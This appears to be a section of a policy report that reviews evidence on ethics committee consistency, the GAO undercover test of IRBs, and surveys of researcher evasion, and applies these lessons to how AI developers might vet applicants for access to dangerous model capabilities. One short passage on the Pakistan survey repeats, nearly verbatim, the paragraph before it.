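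The individual decisions are more informative than kappa here. Of the 54 decisions, 42 were provisional, meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information first. Ten of the 11 unanimous cases were provisional, and an application would probably get that answer from most committees. Six applications received at least one rejection, but only one received three. In the other five cases, at least one committee was willing to consider a proposal that another had rejected. When one committee rejected an application, each of the others also rejected it 44% of the time, compared with an overall rejection rate of 17%. These percentages rest on only nine rejections, but they suggest that a second committee shares the first one's serious objections slightly less than half the time.

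England's Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates the health service's ethics committees, tests their consistency by giving many of them the same application, in exercises it calls Shared Ethical Debate. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises. One used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other used a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborn babies to share their parents' bed. Both times, the committees knew it was an exercise and couldn't question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe thought the decisions would probably have been different if the committees had been able to question them.

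Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided both problems. They sent the same application to 12 committees whose members didn't know that other committees were reviewing it. The proposed trial would compare stopping milk feeds with continuing them, both common practices, in premature babies having blood transfusions. The researchers attended six of the committees' meetings, were available by telephone for the others, and standardised their written replies.

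Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out. One wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises". Another committee at first called the method unethical but accepted it after seeing more data. A researcher rejected by one of the three would have had an 82% chance of approval from another of the twelve picked at random. Gale and colleagues suggest trying another committee when a well-argued defence has failed, which the HRA's guidance allows. Their result comes from a single trial with a deliberately contentious consent process, and only 27 of the 88 committees the HRA approached agreed to take part.

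For each comparison, the table shows the chance that two of the committees, picked at random, made the same decision on the same proposal. The figures come from the published counts, with outright approval in Angell's study counted as provisional approval.

| Comparison | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two committees agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plous and Herzog, 150 animal protocols | 50, two per protocol | Four options | No better than unrelated decisions |
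| Angell and colleagues, 18 applications | 3 | Mostly provisional | 76%, against 66% by chance |
| Trace and Kolstoe, herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 rejections | 49% |
| Trace and Kolstoe, sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 rejections | 61% |
| Gale and colleagues, premature babies | 12 | 9 approvals, 3 rejections | 59% |

Committees may flatly contradict each other less often than these figures suggest. A 2007 review found 26 articles that reported differences between committees in Europe and the United States. Only five reported that some committees approved a protocol that others rejected. All 26 reported that committees asked for different changes and clarifications, on matters such as consent, recruitment, payment and scientific design, so for most researchers inconsistency affects which revisions they have to make.

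This is more reassuring for ethics committees than for an AI developer. Most of the articles were anecdotal reports by researchers seeking approval for their own studies. They had presumably tried to write acceptable proposals, which leaves few rejections to disagree about. Committees with quite different opinions can also all settle on requesting revisions, since it is a middle option. Agreement on ordinary applications helps a developer mainly by sparing honest customers trouble. Safety depends on the few applications that at least one competent reviewer would refuse, and the committees in Angell's study disagreed most about those.

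### Noticing the same problems

Reviewers who agree on a decision may still have noticed different things. This matters for AI access because a developer that knows the reason for a concern has options besides refusing, such as withholding a single ability or asking the applicant one more question.

Trace and Kolstoe sorted the points in each committee's minutes into themes. The 15 committees that read the herbal medicine trial raised 130 themes, but only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. On average, themes that most committees raised made up 23% of a committee's themes for the herbal medicine trial, 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the trial in premature babies. The share was above 50% for only one committee in the three exercises. The HRA has run more than 20 of its shared exercises, and over time the committees' decisions have become more consistent, but their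 reasons still vary widely.

Many of the scattered themes were minor. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the 130 concerned the information sheet for patients. Committees agreed much more about an obvious physical hazard. Of the 20 that read the sleep box study, 19 commented on how parents would use the box. A less obvious hazard got less attention. Of the 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial, 10 commented on how researchers would detect side effects or a worsening infection. The minutes don't show whether the other five missed the issue or were satisfied with the researchers' plan for it.

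In *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. According to a summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but didn't consistently identify what was missing from them. According to the same summary, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the finding about consent forms is safer to rely on.

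That finding plausibly has a counterpart in reviews of AI access. Reviewers can easily see that a form is incomplete, but they have more trouble telling which omission matters. They might therefore ask an applicant for a better certificate when the real problem is an experiment that the applicant described in one vague line.

Reviewers also disagree about how large a risk is after they have noticed it. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 board chairs and asked them to classify the risk of procedures in research on children. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs (81%) classified as minimal risk. The chairs answered individually,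 without a full protocol, so a committee with time to discuss a real study might do better. But doctors had already performed these procedures on enormous numbers of children, while reviewers of AI access have to estimate the risk of things that have hardly happened yet.

### How a stated purpose changes the decision

Reviewers of AI uses pay close attention to what the applicant wants the model for. In *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985), Ceci, Peters and Plotkin tested how a study's aim affects a committee's decision when the treatment of participants stays the same. They sent university committees hypothetical proposals for research on discrimination in hiring. Some versions had a politically sensitive aim, such as looking for discrimination against white applicants. Others had a bland aim, such as asking whether employers favour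 people of a certain height or weight.

Committees rejected the sensitive proposals about twice as often and frequently cited the political impact of what the study might find. Risk to participants was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The APS Observer's *The IRB Review System*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, points out that the guidelines of the time explicitly forbade committees to use social criteria, so the rules can't justify the difference either.

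One weakness of the experiment is that the reviewers knew they were in it. The APS Observer article treats this as perhaps the best case, because people tend to be thorough when they have an audience. But a committee that knows nobody's project is at stake could also feel freer to object on political grounds. Another weakness is that the proposals were about social science and are now four decades old. *Perceived Risk and Review Decisions for Politically Sensitive Research Protocols* (Lemmon and Smith, 2026) describes a similar new experiment, in which participants judge educational research protocols that differ only in how sensitive the topic is. An exploratory part submits the same protocols to boards in Texas. Lemmon and Smith predict lower approval for sensitive topics, but the abstract gives no results.

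The analogy with AI is imperfect because an AI applicant's purpose is relevant to the risk. Suppose two laboratories want a model to predict which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. One wants to choose a vaccine target and the other wants to publish the whole list. The second request is more dangerous, but a reviewer who ignored the purpose would see two identical requests. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, a committee could properly have considered only how participants would be treated.

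The stated purpose of an AI use can also sound worse or better than it is. A security researcher could truthfully write that she studies how ransomware spreads through hospitals, or that she works on the resilience of hospital networks. Reviewers who react to the first description as the committees did to sensitive topics will refuse more candid applicants without catching more liars, because a liar will choose the second. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, reviewers refused about 500 benign ones. If a fifth of benign applicants described their work bluntly and this doubled their refusal rate, reviewers would refuse about 600. Applicants would also learn from one another to write blandly, making their declarations less useful for later audits.

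A developer could reduce this effect by having one reviewer judge the requested abilities without seeing the purpose, and another judge whether the purpose explains the request. It could also easily run the Ceci experiment on its own staff, by giving two groups of reviewers the same technical request with different descriptions of the aim.

### Why committees differ, and whether they should agree

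Klitzman (2011, *The Ethics Police?*) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards for two hours each. Many said they were simply following the regulations. But the boards all have the same regulations, so differences between them must come from something else, such as how they interpret the rules.

Several interviewees gave local values as a reason for keeping review local, and one chair in a rural area saw a contrast between rural and urban communities. In another paper, *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman attributed the discrepancies more to institutions' histories and the personalities involved than to community values. One administrator who was torn over central review worried that somebody "out there in Timbuktu" might offend the local culture.

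The British evidence also suggests that local values probably don't explain much of the disagreement. The three committees that Angell and colleagues compared all served the same region and still disagreed on seven of 18 applications. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) reports that informed consent was the most common subject in those committees' 54 letters, followed by scientific design, and that community considerations came up least often. If personalities and institutional history are the main causes, AI developers should expect differences in their own reviews too. For example, a company that has just been in the news over a misused model will probably judge applications more strictly than it did before.

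Some philosophers think that committees needn't always agree. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin (2004), in *Research ethics committees: Differences and moral judgement*, considered whether committees differ because of moral judgement or for worse reasons. As Angell and colleagues explain, differences in moral judgement might be unavoidable, acceptable or even desirable, whereas differences that come from carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest are faults to remove. The three committees that rejected opt-out consent are a good example of differing moral judgement. They had the same facts as the other nine but gave more weight to a parent's explicit agreement.

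In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan argue that anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions faces a dilemma. A fixed procedure, like an algorithm, produces consistent decisions but leaves out many morally relevant details, which discretion can take into account only by making decisions less consistent. The paper compares ethics review with criminal sentencing, where a fixed tariff can't account for every difference between two offenders, and favours discretion with safeguards. *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, an article from Harvard Medical School, goes further and treats variation as an opportunity for public debate. It proposes that boards should routinely review one another's cases and open their decisions to public comment.

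How well this defence applies to a dangerous AI use depends on what the reviewers disagree about. Suppose two virologists read the laboratory director's request for predictions about immune escape. One thinks the predictions would save a hostile group a year of work, and the other thinks they would save it a week. Both may be reasonable, but they can't both be right, and if the first is right, the second is underestimating a weapons risk. Moral pluralism doesn't help with that kind of disagreement, which needs more evidence or a more expert reviewer.

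Suppose instead that the reviewers agree on the risk but disagree about whether a better vaccine is worth it. This is the kind of moral disagreement that Edwards and colleagues had in mind, but the case for letting each reviewer decide is weaker here than it is for ethics committees. A hospital's committee judges risks to people who mostly live nearby and will be asked for their consent, whereas an outbreak could harm people anywhere without their consent. And if one approval is enough, differences in moral outlook let the most permissive reviewer set the policy for everyone, which is the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe. It would be more sensible for a developer or a government to decide how much risk is acceptable and leave its reviewers to judge how much risk each application carries.

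The argument for discretion is stronger when reviewers are judging the facts. A fixed checklist leaves out details that could reveal a danger, just as it leaves out details that matter morally. A deceptive applicant can also learn the list and write an application to satisfy it, a problem that sentencing guidelines mostly don't have. Discretion is harder to prepare for, but a refused applicant can hope for a more lenient reviewer next time, so it works best when reviewers can see earlier refusals.

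Disagreement can be useful if reviewers pool what they notice instead of only counting votes. No committee raised more than 37 of the 130 themes in the herbal medicine exercise, so a second committee's minutes would usually have contained points that the first one's lacked. Most of these points would have been a nuisance to the researchers, but a developer looking for one dangerous detail might find it worthwhile to read a long list of mostly trivial concerns.

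### Agreement and accuracy

If a question has a right answer, disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. When two reviewers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree in a share A of cases, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + A) / 2 or lower than (1 − A) / 2. With 60% agreement, their average accuracy is between 20% and 80%, so at least a fifth of their answers are wrong, even though nobody knows which.

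High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because reviewers who always agree could always be wrong. As A approaches 1, the lower limit on accuracy therefore falls to zero. When dangers are rare, even reviewers who agree and are usually right can miss them all. Two reviewers who approved all 10,000 applicants in the earlier example would agree every time and be right about 99.9% of them, but would stop none of the 10 dangerous ones. A reform that made committees more consistent could leave them no better at finding danger, or make them worse if it taught them all to look for the same dangers.

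Most of the comparisons had no known right answer. If nine committees approve a trial and three reject it, the vote doesn't show whether the trial was ethical. Goldman and Katz had the clearest answer, because their protocols contained known faults, but even their answer was open to dispute. The chair of one participating board objected that boards weren't responsible for judging scientific design, so a board that missed a design flaw hadn't failed.

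The APS Observer article proposes measuring harm instead. For a year, a board would approve a random half of its applications without review and review the other half as usual, then compare how many problems arose in each. The article argues that only a difference between the halves would show that review reduces risk, and it reports finding no hard evidence that review does so. Running such an experiment on access to the most capable biology models would be reckless. It would also be uninformative, since with 10 dangerous applicants in 10,000, each half would contain about five, and most of those might never cause visible harm.

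A developer could learn more from dummy applications like those in Angell's study if each contained a danger that experts had agreed on in advance. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 dummies mixed in with real applications, the developer could estimate s at 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If the dummies contained only true declarations, the developer couldn't use them to estimate r, the rate at which reviewers detect a false declaration. The committee comparisons don't provide an estimate of r either, because none tested whether a committee could catch an applicant who was lying.

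## An undercover test and confidential surveys: false and shaped applications

GAO investigators sent three American boards a made-up study from a made-up company, so these boards, unlike the committees in those comparisons, had to deal with an applicant who was lying. The test was tiny, but it bears directly on r, the rate at which reviewers detect a false declaration. In confidential surveys, researchers are asked which rules they have evaded.

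### The invented device

Kutz described the operation to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Between January 2008 and March 2009, the investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox as its address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They assembled the protocol from material on the internet and left parts of it vague. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, which need the agency's approval before a trial can begin. According to Katsnelson's news report on the hearing, *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators modelled the device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn after adverse events. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the doctor in charge.

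They sent all this to three independent boards and communicated with them only by email and fax. One board, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and the board approved the study by seven votes to none, describing the device in its minutes as "probably very safe".

The deception worked mainly because the company falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale as equivalent to one on the market. Coast accepted this as evidence that it didn't need to assess the risk any further. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance.

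One of the other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators withdrew because they thought they lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers. When they phoned afterwards, someone at the second board called the protocol "junk", and a member of the third said it was the riskiest thing he had seen there.

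### Checking facts and judging risk

| | Coast IRB | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged CV and licence | Not questioned | Not questioned | Not questioned |
| Evidence that the device was safe | Approved without seeing any | Asked for the animal results | Objected that there was none |
| View of the risk | "Probably very safe" | Feared infection and sepsis | Too risky |
| Decision | Unanimous approval | Did not approve | Unanimous rejection |

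All three boards failed to spot the forgeries, but two saw the danger. The application contained false information about the company, the doctor and the device's history but described a hazardous procedure fairly candidly. The two refusals are therefore better evidence about s, the detection of danger in a true description, than about r. Someone who wanted an AI model for a weapon would presumably disguise the procedure too, leaving reviewers who examined only the science with nothing to object to.

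At Coast, the board skipped the risk assessment because it believed a false claim of FDA clearance that it hadn't checked. Kutz mentions this claim only in connection with Coast. If the other boards never received it, that may partly explain why they performed better. They were still right to ask for safety data, and Coast could have done the same whatever the FDA had decided.

One of three boards approved the single test protocol, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 91% for the true approval rate. The test therefore shows that such an approval could happen, but provides very little evidence of how often. The investigators probably made approval more likely than average by picking boards with lighter initial paperwork than others. But they also knew little about surgery and gave up at the first serious questions, which a dishonest device engineer might have answered.

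The questions worked as a signal, like education in Spence's model, because they were harder for impostors to answer. A real company would already have had animal results on file, while the impostors would have had to make them up. Making up results has probably become much easier since 2008, because a language model can now draft a plausible animal study in minutes. An AI developer would do better to ask for evidence held by somebody else, such as the laboratory that ran the tests.

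### A committee and an assurance that nobody checked

The investigators also invented a fake review board. They gave it a website, advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the US health department through an online form. A real company sent it a protocol because it wanted to add a clinic to ongoing trials involving invasive surgery, and five other companies made enquiries. The company's research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have authorised it without registering anywhere. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

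The fictitious device company then applied for a federal assurance, which is an institution's promise to follow the rules on human research and a condition of federal funding. It named the bogus board as its reviewer. The department approved the application based on an online form and a faxed signature. The law required the department to consider whether the board was adequate, but the department didn't check whether applicants' statements were true. It had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month.

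Officials replied that a fraud would probably be discovered when the company applied for money. But the company displayed its assurance number on its website, and representatives of one of the boards that rejected the protocol said the number had given the company credibility.

AI developers that ask for registration numbers and accreditations could be misled in the same way. A credential is only as reliable as the checks its issuer made, and an applicant can use one unchecked credential to obtain the next. Looking up the number in the official directory would not have exposed the deception, since the department had listed both the bogus board and the bogus company.

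### What happened to Coast

Coast IRB said in *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009) that its own routine audit had exposed the fraud on March 6. Virginia's licensing authority had no record of the doctor, the FDA had no record of the clearance number, and the trial's address was a strip mall. Coast terminated the trial, reported the matter to the FBI and the Justice Department, and suggested that the operation might have been illegal.

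Katsnelson writes that Coast began to go through the data only when Congress asked it to appear at the hearing. Coast's own statement is consistent with this, because it places the subcommittee's request for an interview before Coast's notice of the fraud. The audit is more useful for showing how little effort the checks required. Coast could have contacted the licensing authority, visited the address and searched the FDA's records before the vote.

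Coast also argued that boards had no reason to look for such blatant fakery because it never happens, but a board that doesn't check credentials would have trouble knowing that. The medical director of another independent board told Katsnelson it was "completely ridiculous" that Coast hadn't caught the study early on. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official, thought some independent boards were careful and others were quick and took applicants at their word.

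The FDA then sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* (2009) reports that Coast stopped approving new studies and recruiting patients, and soon announced that it was closing. About 300 active trials had to move to other boards. The episode gave every commercial board a strong reason to check its applicants, but only because somebody had tested one of the boards. Coast had continued to operate after an earlier FDA warning letter, sent in March 2008, about its use of expedited review.

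### What researchers admit

Real applicants rarely forge a medical licence. The best-known evidence on what they do comes from a 2002 postal survey that Martinson, Anderson and de Vries published in *Nature* in 2005. They asked early- and mid-career US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about their behaviour over the previous three years. The news site ENN reports that 3,247 replied, roughly 40% of recipients. *Naughty Scientists* (Dagani, 2005) reports that only 0.3% admitted ignoring major rules that protect human subjects. Nearly 8% said they had circumvented aspects of the rules they judged minor.

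These percentages correspond to about 10 and 250 people. The rates among scientists who study humans must be somewhat higher, since the sample included chemists, physicists and others to whom these rules didn't apply. The respondents also decided for themselves what was minor. An applicant whose plans drift makes the same judgement when she decides that a change is too small to mention, and a reviewer might disagree.

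The survey can't show how many of the 250 misled a committee, because circumventing a rule could mean leaving something out of an application or skipping a signature on a consent form. An NIH committee pointed out in its teaching material (NIH 2006) that *Nature* had not printed the survey's questions or instructions. Dagani reports complaints that many questions were vague enough to cover innocent behaviour, and the opposite worry that the worst offenders didn't reply.

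Underreporting is probably the bigger problem. *Measuring the prevalence*, a survey of psychologists, warns that self-reports of stigmatised behaviour are likely to understate it, and that researchers can easily deceive themselves about questionable practices. A 2024 study by Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, covered by SciTechDaily, found that researchers also tend to rate themselves above their colleagues at following good research practice. A researcher who left an awkward detail out of a protocol may sincerely believe that she followed the rules.

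De Vries, Anderson and Martinson also held focus groups and published the results in 2006 as *Normal misbehavior*. In *Scientists say rules and pressures to produce lead to everyday misbehaviors* (2006), De Vries recalls scientists who thought some rules were ridiculous and had to decide whether to follow them. In one department, for example, half the doctors prescribed one headache drug and half prescribed another. They wanted to find out which worked better, but the board required informed consent from every patient, even though each would have received one of the two drugs anyway. Some participants couldn't tell whether they were cheating. The same project's survey found that 51.7% of scientists had failed to follow the rules of a research grant, according to The Scientist (2006), so evasion of ethics rules was fairly modest by comparison.

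Two more recent surveys report much higher figures. For *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, Hailu, Wolde and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of health researchers at an Ethiopian university and had them drop anonymous questionnaires into sealed boxes. Of the 244 who replied (82%), 12.3% said they had conducted research on people without a committee's prior approval and 17.2% said they had not obtained proper consent. The response rate is excellent, but the totals are slightly inconsistent, since the paper gives 37.7% for at least one form of misconduct and 40.6% for fabrication and falsification alone.

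*Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan* (Fahim, Sadaf and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 654 people in 2022. Sixty-one percent said they had studied human subjects without approval more than once, and another 30% said they had done so once. These numbers are weak evidence because the questionnaire spread through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and because two unrelated items, on circumventing ethics rules and on pressuring students to take part in research, have identical counts in all three answer categories.

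The questionnaire circulated through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Two unrelated items, one on circumventing ethics rules and one on pressuring students to take part in research, have the same counts in all three answer categories.

### Whether unfair review breeds deceit

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argue in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that boards may cause some of the dishonesty they are supposed to prevent. They draw on research showing that people at work judge the fairness of a decision by its outcome, how it was made and how politely they were treated. A researcher who thinks a board has been unfair on these counts may feel entitled to deceive it. Because boards rarely detect such deceit, overzealous review could leave participants less safe.

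Koocher describes the supporting material in *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006). He and Keith-Spiegel sent out more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires, and about 400 to 600 people replied, some with stories. One researcher lost two appeals, then submitted a paper with contrived data for publication and reported that his procedures had conformed to the board's demands. Another routinely started collecting data before approval because she thought reviews took too long. The stories show that some researchers attribute their deceit to problems with the review process. They don't show that fairer treatment would have kept those researchers honest, and people who break rules have an obvious motive to call the rules unfair.

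The pair also planned an experiment, described in a grant summary on Grantome. Researchers would read about a colleague's misconduct after a board had treated him either justly or unjustly. The pair predicted that readers of the unjust version would judge the misconduct less serious and feel more sympathy for him. The summary gives no result. Even a clear result would concern how people judge somebody else's deceit, and would not directly show whether they would commit it themselves.

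A larger survey offers partial support. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* reports on a questionnaire mailed in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 faculty at 50 leading US universities. Those who felt fairly treated at work reported better conduct. But this finding concerns the workplace in general, and pressure could explain both the resentment and the misconduct. In the Ethiopian survey, researchers under pressure to publish had about three times the odds of misconduct, although the confidence interval ran from barely above 1 to nearly 10.

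Wynn (2011), in *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, surveyed 315 researchers who study communities by living among them, a group with a reputation for disliking ethics review. Only 48% agreed that committees treated researchers fairly, though most of the rest were neutral. Among those whose committee had asked for major changes, 32% thought the changes would harm participants and 8% thought they would protect them. Yet 76% always or usually sought approval, mostly because they had to. Twelve people said they didn't apply because the process was too tedious or unreasonable, and eleven because formal review wouldn't make their work more ethical, together about 8% of those who answered. Wynn recruited partly through her own contacts, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that resentment of review is much more common than avoidance.

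The resentment has lasted. In *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025), Morris recalls that when he applied to volunteer in his own brain-scanning study, the board asked how he would obtain consent from himself. The article proposes new principles for boards and does not recommend deceiving them.

Unfair review probably encourages some evasion, but nobody has measured how much. AI developers could find out more easily than boards can. They could give some refused applicants a full explanation and others a bare refusal, then compare how many return with a different account of the same work. However, an explanation that seems fair to an honest applicant also helps a dishonest one see what to conceal.

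### Omission, wording and shopping

Applicants can get past a reviewer without making a false statement. Some researchers in Koocher's examples filled their protocols with boring detail and left out the controversial parts. Omission is safer than lying because the applicant can say she didn't think the detail mattered. A reviewer can remove this excuse by asking a specific question. If the form asks whether the work will involve making a virus more transmissible, an applicant who wants to hide it has to write "no", and the developer can later hold her to that answer.

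Wording a plan to suit the reviewers is more innocent and probably more common. Wynn describes how stories of bad experiences with committees circulate among ethnographers. An ethnographer who hears that a committee thinks like a medical researcher may write her next application in clinical language while planning the same fieldwork as before. Committees' requests can also encourage applicants to invent details. One committee asked an ethnographer to list her interview questions before a year of fieldwork in which she expected to ask about a thousand, including everyday ones such as what was for breakfast.

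An AI developer that demanded a precise list of tasks months in advance would get similar answers. Honest applicants would invent plausible tasks and later depart from them for harmless reasons. The declaration would then be a worse baseline for audits, because the many harmless departures would make the important ones harder to find.

An applicant can shop for approval without misstating anything, by sending the same candid protocol to one board after another. GAO's test, which came soon after the FDA dropped its plan to make researchers disclose earlier reviews, showed how easily this could work. Two boards would not approve the protocol, but a third did, and a real company would have needed only one approval. The boards had no way to learn about one another's reviews. When the investigators called the second board, someone there asked whether anyone else had approved the study.

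The test shows only that shopping can succeed, so it doesn't contradict the FDA's view that shopping was rare. The abandoned disclosure rule wouldn't have stopped GAO's fictitious company, which lied about everything else and could have lied about earlier reviews too. Requiring applicants to disclose earlier reviews would mainly restrain honest people who hope for a more lenient reviewer. To stop applicants who lie, reviewers would need to share their refusals directly with each other.

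The replies to "Fast Approval!" suggest a milder kind of shopping for a board, in which companies choose one before any has refused them, perhaps only for its speed. But if speed attracts customers and careful review takes time, a board that checks everything will lose business to one that doesn't. The same could happen among AI developers that compete for the same laboratories and security firms as customers.

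### Rare malicious applicants

Surveys of ordinary researchers can't count people who plan serious harm. In the earlier example, 10 applicants in 10,000 were dangerous. At that rate, a survey with 3,247 replies would include about three such people, if they replied and told the truth. If one respondent in a thousand ticked the wrong box, false confessions would be about as common as real ones.

*A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity* collected 238 published cases of misconduct and found that 20.2% involved breaches of laws and regulations, such as missing consent or committee approval. These cases also provide little evidence about successful deception, because they include only misconduct that somebody discovered and thought worth writing about.

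The surveys are more useful for estimating how many benign applicants will look suspicious. Using the figure for minor evasion, suppose 8% of the 9,990 benign applicants shape their applications, and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones lie. A reviewer who identified shaped applications perfectly would flag about 800 benign people and 8 dangerous ones. Only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be dangerous, so a developer should treat evasiveness as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof of bad intent.

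Researchers and attackers also have different motives. Researchers who feel wronged by a board, or who can't see the point of a rule, might become more candid if the board treated them better, but better treatment won't change the plans of someone who wants to poison a city. Still, if busy academics with no training in deception can get a protocol approved by leaving out the awkward part, a determined attacker can do the same with more preparation.

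To measure r, a developer would have to repeat GAO's test with many more false applications and with impostors who know the science. Three missed forgeries out of three are compatible with a detection rate as high as 71%, while thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 12%.

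## Administrative records: workload, delay and what repeated review changed

Coast could have searched the FDA's records for the invented device in a few minutes, but GAO reported in 1996 that some American boards had so many studies that they could spend only one or two minutes on each. The FDA had found a board that considered as many as 200 proposals and ongoing studies at one meeting, and several experts described meetings that covered 100 to 150.

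In many such cases, one or more members had examined each study closely before the meeting, so the review was less careless than the full board's minute or two suggests. But the other members relied on these primary reviewers and were less prepared to notice problems, so a committee of fifteen might give a proposal little more scrutiny than one or two people would. Board members and researchers also told GAO that consent forms took up a good portion of the meetings, at the expense of research design. An access reviewer who is short of time could easily set the same priorities, since checking that a form is complete is quicker than working out what an experiment could produce.

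Two years later the health department's inspector general concluded that boards were reviewing too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. Investigators visited six academic health centres, where the latest meetings had typically lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda had 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events (medical problems that participants suffer during a study). If a board had divided its time equally, each item would have received about 100 seconds. If it had spent the whole meeting on new studies, each would have received about eight minutes. The number of new studies at these centres had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while many boards still had the same staff and budget.

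Studies already under way got the least attention. At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One member said he looked through the summaries of ongoing studies during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had. A reviewer who works like this will miss most applicants who drift from what was approved, because a committee would be most likely to see that drift in amendments and annual reviews.

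The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so a typical board was probably less rushed. The inspector general did not claim that the rush was causing widespread harm. CancerNetwork reported that a follow-up nearly two years later found minimal progress on workload.

### Recent workload and delay

The federal registry of boards is a poor guide to how much they review today. In 2023 GAO found 96 organisations that had entered the same number of protocols for every board they ran, 301 boards in all. One organisation had added up the protocols of its eight boards and reported the total for each board, so its workload looked eight times too large. The Office for Human Research Protections did not verify these numbers, although it and the FDA use them to choose which boards to inspect. National surveys are rare. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior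 to the 2019 Implementation* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) surveyed board members and researchers, and PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, called it the first comprehensive profile in 20 years.

The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York received 9,718 submissions in 2024, according to its *December 2024 Dashboard Report*. Of the 643 that arrived in December, 98 were new studies, 269 were changes to approved studies and 220 were continuing reviews. Virginia Commonwealth University also handled more changes than new studies in the first quarter of 2026, 233 compared with 62, according to its *HRPP Metrics for January – March 2026*. If an AI developer took changes of use as seriously as these committees take changes to studies, its reviewers would probably spend more time on existing users than on new applicants.

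The closest thing to a national figure for turnaround times comes from AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes. AAHRPP takes its numbers from the reports and applications of accredited organisations, according to its *Metrics on HRPP Performance*. These organisations may be better run than the rest. Indiana University prints AAHRPP's 2022 medians beside its own results. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, publishes monthly medians, and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai publishes annual ones in its *2024 Annual Dashboard Report*. The table gives median calendar days from submission to approval for new studies.

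| | Full committee | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP medians, 2022 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| UT Southwestern, monthly, December 2023 to December 2024 | 38 to 85 | 24 to 51 | 9 to 25 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | 59 | 62 | – |
| VCU, monthly, January to March 2026 | 31.5 to 41 | 18 to 43, with exempt studies included | – |

Some of these medians are based on very few studies; VCU's 41 days, for example, is the median of four. At Mount Sinai, expedited studies took slightly longer than those that went to the full committee, so sorting applications by risk does not guarantee a faster answer for the safer ones.

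Turnaround time measures delay and is weak evidence of how closely anybody read the protocol. In AAHRPP's figures, full-committee studies took a median of 14 days to reach the committee's review and 42 days to reach approval. Much of the difference is probably time researchers spend revising documents and waiting for a reply. Anthropic's targets of two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next are much shorter than 42 days, but this doesn't mean that its reviewers read less. A developer has a stronger reason to hurry, because a security team responding to a break-in can't wait six weeks.

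### One protocol before many committees

Committees often spent this time on a protocol that other committees were also reviewing, because a study that ran at many hospitals was traditionally reviewed by each hospital's committee. Records of these studies show how much work and delay the additional reviews caused and, to some extent, what they changed for participants.

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001), by Silverman and colleagues, compared 16 boards that had approved the same trial. The trial tested whether patients with acute lung injury did better when a ventilator gave them smaller breaths. Some differences between the boards plainly affected how well patients were protected. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed researchers to obtain consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part.

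The consent forms are more discouraging, because 13 of the 16 lacked at least one basic element that federal regulations require, even though each had passed a separate review. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. Board members had told GAO in 1996 that they spent most of their time on consent forms, and comparing a form with a list of required elements is about the easiest task a reviewer has.

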